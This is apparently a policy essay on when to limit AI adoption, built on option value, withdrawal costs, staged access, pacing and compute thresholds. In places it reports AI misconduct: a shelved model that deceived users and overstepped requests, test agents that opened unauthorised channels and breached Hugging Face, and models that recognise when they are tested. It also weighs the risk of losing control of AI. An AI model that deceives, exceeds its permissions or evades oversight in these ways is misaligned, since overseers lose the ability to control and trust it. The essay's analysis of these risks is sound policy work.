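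With limited use, the country gets 4 units at first. Later it gets 30 more if the system is safe and withdraws the system if not, so limited use is worth 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 28. Wide use is worth 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, minus the expected loss if the system is harmful. In that case, the country loses K if it withdraws the system, or 70 if it keeps it (the harm of 100 minus the benefit of 30). It will choose the smaller loss, so wide use is worth 34 minus 0.2 times the smaller of K and 70.

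| Cost of withdrawal after wide use (K) | Value of wide use | Value of limited use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 28 |
| 30 | 28 | 28 |
| 50 | 24 | 28 |
| 70 or more | 20 | 28 |

Limited use is better once K exceeds 30. A government that ignored what it would learn later would choose wide use at any K, because it would value later use at 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 and compare 20 units for wide use with 14 for limited use. This calculation omits the option value of limited use, which is another 14 units.

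K consists mainly of the investment that withdrawing the system would strand and the losses of users who had come to depend on it. Estimates of both are rough, but they may be good enough, because the decision changes only at K = 30.

K also grows over time. Suppose the country already uses the system widely, will learn the truth in several years, and could hold the system at its present scale until then. Expanding it for another year would bring 2 more units of benefit. If that raised K from 40 to 45, the expected cost would rise by a fifth of 5, or 1 unit, and expansion would be worthwhile. If it raised K from 40 to 55, the expected cost would rise by 3 units and the country should hold back. As long as K is below 70, each year's decision depends on how fast the cost of control is rising, even if it is already high.

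### When prevention is irreversible too

The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that spending to prevent harm can be as irreversible as the harm itself. If a power company installs equipment to capture a pollutant and scientists later find the pollutant harmless, the company can't get its money back. So option value can also be a reason to delay prevention.

Suppose a regulator could spend 15 units now on laboratories that are useful only against one suspected harm, which has a 20 per cent chance of being real. If it waits a year and learns the truth, it will spend the money only if the harm is real, which comes to 3 units on average. Waiting therefore saves an average of 12 units, and is the better choice unless the year's delay would do more than 60 units of damage if the harm is real. Limits on AI also cause losses that cannot be reversed, because nobody can go back and treat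 the patients whom a delayed medical tool would have helped.

Expecting to learn more also affects the decision, even when nothing is irreversible. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a society that consumes something that may do damage later and expects to learn from science how much. The society has a reason to consume more now, because it will be able to respond better later, and a reason to consume less, because the news may be bad. The second reason is stronger only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

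In symbols, if u(c) is a person's satisfaction from consuming an amount c, prudence is −u‴/u″ and risk aversion is −u″/u′. In the form of u that economists use most often, these equal (γ + 1)/c and γ/c, where γ describes the person's attitude to risk. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. A person whose γ is 1 would be indifferent to a fifty-fifty bet that either doubled or halved their consumption. Most people would probably refuse that bet, which puts their γ above 1, so the condition fails.

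Greater scientific uncertainty, meaning that later research will settle more, therefore doesn't automatically justify more precaution. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility supports precaution, but find that these other effects leave the general case for precaution with a weak basis in economics. The AI system example avoids this difficulty because it simply adds up units of benefit.

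### When only wide use reveals the harm

The example also assumes that the country learns the truth whichever option it chooses. Suppose instead that only wide use reveals the harm, so the country learns nothing from limited use. Full use still looks worthwhile on average, so the country goes ahead and gets 4 + 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 14. Wide use is still worth at least 20, so it is now the better choice however large K is. Limited use keeps withdrawal free, but the country gains nothing from this because it never finds out that it should withdraw.

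Most real cases probably lie between these two. If limited use has a probability p of revealing a harm that exists, it is worth 14 + 14p. When K is 70 or more, limited use is better if p is above 43 per cent. When K is 50, p has to be above 71 per cent. A small trial that would probably miss the harm is therefore a poor reason to delay wide use, and a government that wants to limit a technology has to make sure it learns about possible harms while the limits are in place.

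### Two models of AI adoption

Economists who study AI disagree about when to adopt it, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has already adopted it may be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage those uses would do. In the model, time reveals whether the technology is harmful, however few sectors have adopted it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society learns as fast by waiting as by adopting.

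In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it happens after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, at a cost of one to five times their output. By Bayes' rule, the 20 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. About 29 per cent of sectors should be using it after 30 years, 78 per cent after 40, and all soon after. If the gap is 1.8 points, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster improvement slows full adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future more valuable,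 so a few years' delay matters less.

These delays are long partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector gains almost nothing by switching in the early years. If the new technology started out 20 per cent better, the first sectors would adopt it after about 3 years instead of 18, according to the same formula.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Firms may even adopt in the wrong order, since a social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector's potential damage. A simpler policy lets sectors with low potential damage choose freely and bars the others until the technology proves fairly safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early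 adoption might help people learn about misuse, and that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about the harm by using the technology. The model has two periods. Full adoption is certain to reveal a harm, and adoption at half the full rate reveals it half the time. Suppose that full use brings 1 unit of benefit per period, that a harmful technology also does 4 units of damage per period, and that the chance of harm is 30 per cent. Full use in the first period then loses 0.2 units on average. The country stops using the technology if it proves harmful, but there is a 70 per cent chance that it proves safe and brings another unit of benefit in the second period. That adds 0.7 units on average, for a total gain of 0.5, so the country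 should accept the early loss to learn whether the technology is safe.

If nobody can reverse adoption, the result depends on the planner's initial beliefs. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, a planner who expects to learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who expects to learn from use should start at two-thirds of full adoption. With a 28 per cent chance, the first planner would reject the technology, but the second should start at about 43 per cent of full adoption. The table gives Gans's general results, in which an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence.

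| How people learn about the harm | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect on early adoption if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | More | Less for an optimist, sometimes more for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory or through time alone | None | Less for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

Each model fits some of AI's harms. Testers measured Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability before general release, so discovering it didn't require widespread use. Laboratory tests are much less informative about how people will change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which might discourage students by making assessment harder but could also give them personal tuition. The effect on junior hiring also can't appear until employers use AI.

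However, researchers may learn more when half of employers use AI than when all of them do, because universal use leaves no comparison group. This supports the proposal in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) to run more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI development. In another paper, Gans finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That seems right for harms that courts can trace and firms can afford to pay for, but liability would do little about a harm large enough to bankrupt the firm responsible.

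### Speed limits and pilots

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back. The firm knows at least as much as the government about the dangers, but it may ignore harm to others or gain an unusually large share of the benefits. The government can cap how far the firm may scale up by each date and revise the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no other policy guarantees a better result, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours risk.

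For example, a regulator might allow a new system one million users in its first year and ten million in its second, but keep the limit at one million if hospitals report problems. The government doesn't need to tax or penalise a firm that stays below the cap. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows is probably also waiting for evidence, and since it cares less about harm than society does, its caution usually benefits society too.

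When the number of possible scales is finite, this is also the only such policy that a government never has reason to abandon later. Even with the proof, the government still has to estimate the harm, because the right cap is the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and that depends on how dangerous the technology is. It also has to be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

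Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight, they think the proposed pause was premature, because later systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling up. The lack of significant harm doesn't prove that the risk was small, but what people learned from scaling up is the argument for learning by doing.

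How much people learn from early use also depends on how they organise it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a firm's decision to adopt AI, distinguishes what the firm learns in a pilot from what it learns in full production. A pilot can be valuable even below production scale if the firm develops testing methods it can reuse on other models and makes sure it can switch models. Lessons from full deployment may apply only to the system the firm has already bought. The same distinction applies to governments. A trial with a comparison group and a plan for ending it raises p in the example above, whereas a larger rollout without these may raise only K. Competition makes waiting and piloting less attractive, since a firm that delays may lose customers to rivals.

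### Putting a price on flexibility

All these calculations need a probability of harm, and Collingridge thought nobody could supply one for a new technology. He recommended choosing flexible options instead. Croy objects that this advice is useless without the forecasts that Collingridge rejected. An official in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution from cars couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so the value of flexibility is hardest to estimate in the cases where Collingridge most recommends it. Mistakes may be inevitable but rare or trivial, so their inevitability alone doesn't justify choosing flexibility. Sometimes speed also matters more than flexibility, as it did in the search for a cure for AIDS.

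In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. A regulator can find out today how long a data centre takes to build, or whether a developer can recall a model. Genus and Stirling similarly read Collingridge as more concerned with an innovation's present qualities, such as openness and reversibility, than with its eventual results. They add that people who know little about a technology may still be able to avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions. The persistent chemicals are a good example, because their high control cost was foreseeable.

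Liebert and Schmidt instead reply that people often know more about a technology early on than the dilemma implies. In much modern research, scientists develop a technology with particular uses in mind, so others can examine those purposes before any product exists. This works better for AI that a firm designs to screen job applicants than for a general chatbot, whose users invent many of its uses.

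These replies explain how to recognise a flexible option but not how much to give up for it. One approach is to work out how likely a withdrawal must be to justify limited use. In the first example, limited use gives up 6 units and saves K if the system has to be withdrawn. If K is 60, limited use is worthwhile as long as the chance of a withdrawal is above 10 per cent. The government then only has to judge whether more than one such system in ten will turn out to be bad enough to withdraw, without foreseeing what the harm will be.

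That is still a prediction, so Croy is right that some prediction is unavoidable, but it is much less demanding than the kind Collingridge had in mind. It may still be hard to make without knowing how many early warnings prove right.

Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. When people know little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure some are corrigible. A health service could let most of its hospitals rely on AI for scheduling while a few keep their old methods. This would cost much less than keeping every hospital flexible, and it would preserve a comparison group. The approach wouldn't help with an open-weight model, though, because nobody can recall even a single release. Genus and Stirling admit that Collingridge's preference for small steps also fits poorly with problems such as climate change that seem to require large and urgent ones.

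### The case for resilience

The best-known case against drastic early limits on AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which doesn't imply that its effects will be small. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

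If they are right, dependence on AI will grow slowly and some harms will appear while most organisations can still change course. The surveys of AI use at work fit this view fairly well.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience to catastrophic risks, meaning the ability to absorb a harm and recover from it. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading policy aim. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a rule that let only a few firms hold advanced models would concentrate power in those firms and leave everyone else exposed to their failures.

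Suppose, in the worked example, that two resilience measures, better hospital backups and faster software repairs, would reduce the possible harm from 100 to 40. The loss from keeping a harmful system would then be only 10, so wide use would be worth at least 34 − 0.2 × 10 = 32, compared with 28 for limited use. If the measures cost less than 4 units, wide use with resilience is better than limited use however high K is. Gans draws the related conclusion that the more a government invests in reducing harm, the less it needs to learn in order to avoid that harm.

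Slow adoption is less reassuring about the cost of controlling AI than about its effects on the economy. Investment in data centres is running ahead of adoption, so part of K is already rising. Misuse doesn't require widespread adoption either, since one criminal group with a capable model can attack a hospital that has never used AI.

### Harm that leaves no second chance

Resilience and learning by doing both assume that people can recover from the first serious harm and use what they learned, which would be impossible after human extinction. In the example, wide use reveals the danger before the harm occurs. If it instead revealed the danger only by causing 100 units of harm in the first period, wide use would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 14 if withdrawal were free, and less if it weren't. Limited use would also be worth 14 if it revealed nothing, and more if it revealed anything,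 so learning would no longer be a reason to prefer wide use.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if transformative AI is possible, the case for radical efforts to preserve governments' options is overwhelmingly strong. They acknowledge that acting too early can entrench badly designed rules, and they want governments to build the capacity to act before knowing which rules will be needed.

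In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates what a delay could achieve (this is Li Gan, not the economist Joshua Gans). In the model, waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer but doesn't reveal whether it is dangerous. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI, but can't let any stage of development fall more than a year behind, in case a rival overtakes. Most of the figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the chance of permanently losing control at 75 per cent if developers go at full speed for 18 months, starting from an AI that fully automates software engineering.

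Under one policy, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year and then follows its original path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the delayed path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer can use the rest for safety as well. The risk falls to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for the first two and a half years and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

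The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later risk. If true productivity is below 57 per cent of that, no policy can both stay within the cap and meet the deadline. The 8 per cent figure is already based on a productivity of 69 per cent of the scenario's value, because that is the lowest at which this policy works.

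Many experts would reject the starting figure of 75 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. But the case for delay depends less on this number than it seems to. If the same policy cut a 5 per cent risk in the same proportion, to about 0.5 per cent, it would be worthwhile as long as the catastrophe did more damage than losing about fifteen years of AI services. Permanent loss of human control would surely be worse. Someone who puts the risk at even 5 per cent therefore needs another reason to oppose the delay, such as a belief that the research wouldn't work, that rivals would catch up sooner, or that putting a few firms in charge of AI would create new dangers.

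Narayanan and Kapoor hold that last view, and they reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Their objection applies most strongly to broad restrictions on who may build or use AI, and much less to a temporary limit on one system that has shown a dangerous ability in tests. Anthropic set such a limit when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Other companies could still use Anthropic's existing models, and the head start for defenders also made software more resilient.

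## Choosing precautions that keep later control cheap

Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview was a precaution, an action against a possible harm before anyone had proved it. The company was still able to sell a similar model to everyone two months later. Many useful precautions likewise let a technology go ahead but make it easier to change course if it proves harmful. In the worked example, they would lower K, the cost of withdrawal after wide use. They also impose immediate burdens, often on people who don't benefit from them.

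### Before release

Staged access means giving a model to a small group first and widening the group as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, giving up general sales and offering free use. Other customers waited nine weeks for Fable 5, while defenders used the time to fix flaws.

The programme would have failed if the model had leaked, or if the participants had found flaws faster than they repaired them. Suppose they found 1,000 serious flaws and repaired 400. A general release would then give attackers a powerful tool while 600 known flaws remained unrepaired. The number of unrepaired flaws is therefore a better guide than the number found for deciding when to widen access.

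A developer can also decide not to release a model at all. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Customers lost an expected major improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But they still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI was too cautious, its mistake delayed users by a few weeks, before anyone had built a business on the shelved model or grown attached to it.

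OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't contain it while the developer is still running it. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. The agents had opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not notice until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Staged access therefore has to start inside the company, with limits on what a new model can reach while staff are testing it. The time taken to discover a breach, about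 two months here, is one measure of how well those limits work.

Developers who intend to publish a model's weights can first host the model on their own computers. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability that tests missed, publishing a model with that ability would do 100 units of harm, and a year of hosting would reveal the ability half the time. Hosting first would prevent 5 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. The delay harms users who need to run the model privately, such as a hospital that can't send records to a supplier. Hosting first prevents less harm if a competitor publishes a similar model during the year.

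A year of hosting a model without incident can also give the developer false confidence about releasing its weights. The developer sees what people do with the safeguards on, but anyone with the weights can remove them. Testers would need to study a version without safeguards before the developer publishes the weights.

### During construction

Governments have the most influence over a data centre before they grant its permits. They can require its power plant to connect to the public grid, so that the plant can supply homes if the data centre closes. They can also make the developer bear the risk of weak demand. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff that makes large new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a power company, pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they request, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30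 gigawatts to 13. Developers evidently had not been sure they needed the rest. The tariff interrupts Collingridge's hedging circle at the first step. Without it, the company might have built power lines for the extra requests and charged households for them.

Building in phases limits how much money has been spent when a problem emerges. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion. Suppose building it in five equal phases instead of all at once adds 5 per cent to the cost. If a new rule makes the campus unusable after the first phase, the developer has wasted $8.6 billion instead of $41 billion. If nothing goes wrong, phasing has cost an extra $2 billion. Phasing is worth the extra cost if the chance of such a rule is above about 6 per cent. That threshold is higher if the developer could sell the chips or if phasing delays valuable services. The developer bears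 the extra cost, so it will probably want permission for all five phases at the start. Phasing has failed if officials approve each stage automatically because the roads and power lines were built for the whole campus.

Refusing public guarantees for AI debt costs the government nothing, but it makes borrowing more expensive for developers. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips, then withdrew the suggestion. On a $27 billion loan like Hyperion's, a guarantee that cut the interest rate by one percentage point would save the borrower $270 million a year. But if a later restriction closed the campus and lenders recovered only 60 per cent of their money, taxpayers would owe them $10.8 billion. The guarantee would not change the country's total loss, but it would give the finance ministry a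 reason to oppose the restriction.

Governments can also give guarantees under other names. A promise to compensate investors for changes in the law has much the same effect as a guarantee, and so does a twenty-year contract to buy computing power whether or not anyone needs it. If a government's contracts include such promises, its refusal to give guarantees has failed.

### During adoption

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit plan that it has tested and reviews periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and services. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking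 other rules or harming its clients, and its contract must provide a transition period. Firms must also consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier.

DORA's method suits AI well, even though the regulation was not written for AI, because it starts from the function instead of the technology. A bank needs an exit plan for a model that decides which payments to block as fraud, but not if it uses the same model only to polish emails.

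Suppose a bank pays €0.6 million a year for a fallback in case its AI is withdrawn, perhaps a contract with a second supplier and some staff who can still check payments by hand. A withdrawal lasting 20 working days would cost the bank €9 million without the fallback and €1 million with it. The fallback saves €8 million per withdrawal, so in this example it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a withdrawal is above 0.6/8, or 7.5 per cent.

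| Assumption | Average saving per withdrawal | Yearly chance at which the fallback pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback always works | €8 million | 7.5% |
| Fallback works half the time | €4 million | 15% |
| 40% of withdrawals disable the fallback too | €4.8 million | 12.5% |
| Fallback always works and also saves clients €4 million | €12 million | 5% |

The last line shows why a government might require a fallback instead of leaving the decision to the bank. At a yearly chance of 6 per cent, the bank would lose money on the fallback, but the bank and its clients together would gain.

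Nobody knows the real probability. Since ChatGPT's release there have been two well-documented withdrawals of roughly this length, one in Italy in 2023 and one of Fable 5 in 2026. Each affected only one supplier, so substitutes remained. A bank that depends on one model may have a fairly high chance of losing access to it, but the resulting loss may be well below €9 million. Losing access to all AI would be much worse but is probably much less likely.

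These two risks need different fallbacks. A second AI supplier helps if the first one fails, but not if both rent computers from the same cloud company or if a law covers both. Only people or older software can replace AI altogether, and people lose skills they don't use, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. The bank can best discover such weaknesses through a drill, by switching off its main model for a day. It might find that nobody can find the second supplier's password or that the payment queue doubles by noon, but the disruption would last only a day.

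### Review dates, expiry clauses and triggers

A law can also make later decisions easier by setting dates when legislators must review it. In the Montreal Protocol, for example, governments agreed to reassess the treaty's limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. With a two-thirds majority, they could tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered without ratifying a new agreement. These provisions helped them tighten the original limits on CFCs quickly.

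In *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), Ireland's National Economic and Social Council similarly calls for continuous monitoring and evaluation of AI, so that evidence from real use informs decisions and prevents "technological or policy lock-in". The public pays for the monitoring, which mainly spares governments from having to start a new political campaign each time the evidence changes.

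If legislators do nothing, a law with a review date stays in force, while a law with an expiry clause ends. Expiry suits rules that will probably go out of date, such as a list of dangerous abilities, but it lets opponents end a rule just by preventing a vote. Permits can also expire. If a data centre's operating permit lapsed after five years, the renewal decision would come roughly when the owner had to replace the chips, which is when stopping wastes the least money. Lenders would charge the owner higher interest because the permit might not be renewed.

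A trigger is a measurement that sets off an action agreed in advance. Legislators could decide, for example, that if entry-level hiring falls 10 per cent further in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that use it less, large employers must report how they use AI in hiring. People can agree on this more easily before they know who will lose by it. But a sensitive trigger will go off by accident. If random variation alone exceeds the threshold in 5 per cent of quarters, and quarters are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. Requiring two consecutive quarters lowers that to about 4 per cent but delays the response by three months. Real quarters are not independent, so the 4 per cent figure is too low, though the requirement would probably still reduce false alarms.

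A trigger can also fail without anyone noticing. If the agency that collects the data loses its funding, there will be no measurement to reach the threshold. A well-drafted law would make missing data a reason for review.

### Which uses are essential

Chemical regulators also limit dependence with an essential-use test. In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that a use of an ozone-destroying chemical is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. There must also be no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. CFC asthma inhalers passed, so patients could keep using them for years after CFC hairsprays had disappeared.

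Cousins, Goldenman, Herzke and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to PFAS in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*. They separated uses that society can do without, such as ski wax, from those that have substitutes and those that are still essential. Under this test, regulators don't have to prove harm separately for thousands of compounds. The burden falls on manufacturers and users of the inessential products.

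The test is much harder to apply to a general-purpose technology such as a chatbot, because users decide what it is for with every request, whereas the manufacturer of a waterproof jacket decides its purpose before anyone buys it. People may use one chatbot subscription to write a hospital discharge summary and a birthday poem in the same hour. A regulator could enforce the distinction between uses only by having the supplier monitor what its customers do.

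Adoption can also make a use essential. The call centre in the earlier example could truthfully tell a regulator that it had no feasible alternative to AI, though it had one before it replaced most of its staff. If regulators considered only present alternatives, they would reward firms for eliminating their fallbacks.

Banning trivial uses of AI would not reduce some of its most serious risks. Banning ski wax that contains PFAS reduces pollution because each tin adds a little PFAS to the environment, but stopping people from using a model to write birthday poems would not make it any worse at hacking. The test works best for harms that come from a particular use, such as screening job applicants.

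Advance planning may be especially valuable for emergencies. Before the next suspension, officials could list the users who would keep access, much like the first group to regain Mythos 5, with hospitals and power companies near the top. That would make suspending a model quickly less disruptive.

### Slowing the frontier

Each of these precautions applies to one model, building, firm or law at a time. In 2026 many people inside the industry began to argue that leading developers should slow down together. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

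Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for pacing AI development because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

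Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has since acted on its own by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits.

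*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The company had new internal models in August, September and November. If the rule had applied then, its researchers would have gone without the newest model for about six weeks of those four months, but they could have kept using the previous one.

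A common objection is that a slowdown would help China. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that President Trump warned of this in September. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as saying that America could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge. But Amodei rejects a moratorium too, so the dispute is over how long a delay the country can accept. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. The country can accept one such delay, but a little over four in a row would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down as well.

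Getting them to slow down will be difficult. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Amodei's plan gives the experts some grounds for this view, because it combines safety talks with continued controls on exports to China.

Others distrust the people asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects that the AI industry should not regulate itself, least of all led by the company that is winning. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), suggests a commercial motive for each supporter. Anthropic could turn its strength in safety into an industry standard, OpenAI would gain time to recover its investment, and Elon Musk's xAI could catch up. These motives are plausible. They don't show that a slowdown would be a mistake, but they are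 a good reason to have someone else set the limits and check compliance.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, technology executives met Trump and agreed to an accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

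In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) make a more specific proposal. Auditors would verify how each company divides its computing power, and the share used for research on making AI more capable would then be capped. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research at a runaway pace, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

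The cap depends on how capabilities research is defined, and companies will want to stretch the definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting all of a company's work as capabilities research would be simple and hard to evade but would also restrict safety research. They propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. A company could still defeat the purpose of the cap by making its research more efficient. If models improved as fast as before while the audited share fell, that would be a sign that the cap was failing.

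### What compute thresholds miss

Regulators need a way to measure how advanced a model is if they are to slow frontier AI development or decide which models a law covers. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Each developer would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Developers would agree on this trigger in advance, and it would work early because they know the loss before they start the next stage of training.

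Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own losses. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the paper, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

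| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

The second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a finished product look weak would cost them more. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models and finds less misbehaviour in those with stronger pretraining, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. He calls this preliminary,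 partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Independent evaluators should repeat the comparison, because Anthropic would also be free to keep improving its pretraining if regulators took his advice.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but companies also have more to argue about when the results disagree.

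California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) to identify the most advanced models. According to the paper's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run, because better algorithms now matter more than larger runs.

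Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

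A lower threshold will also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would need about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then keep models with that ability above it for only about two more years. A fixed threshold should therefore have an expiry date and be used with tests of what models can do.

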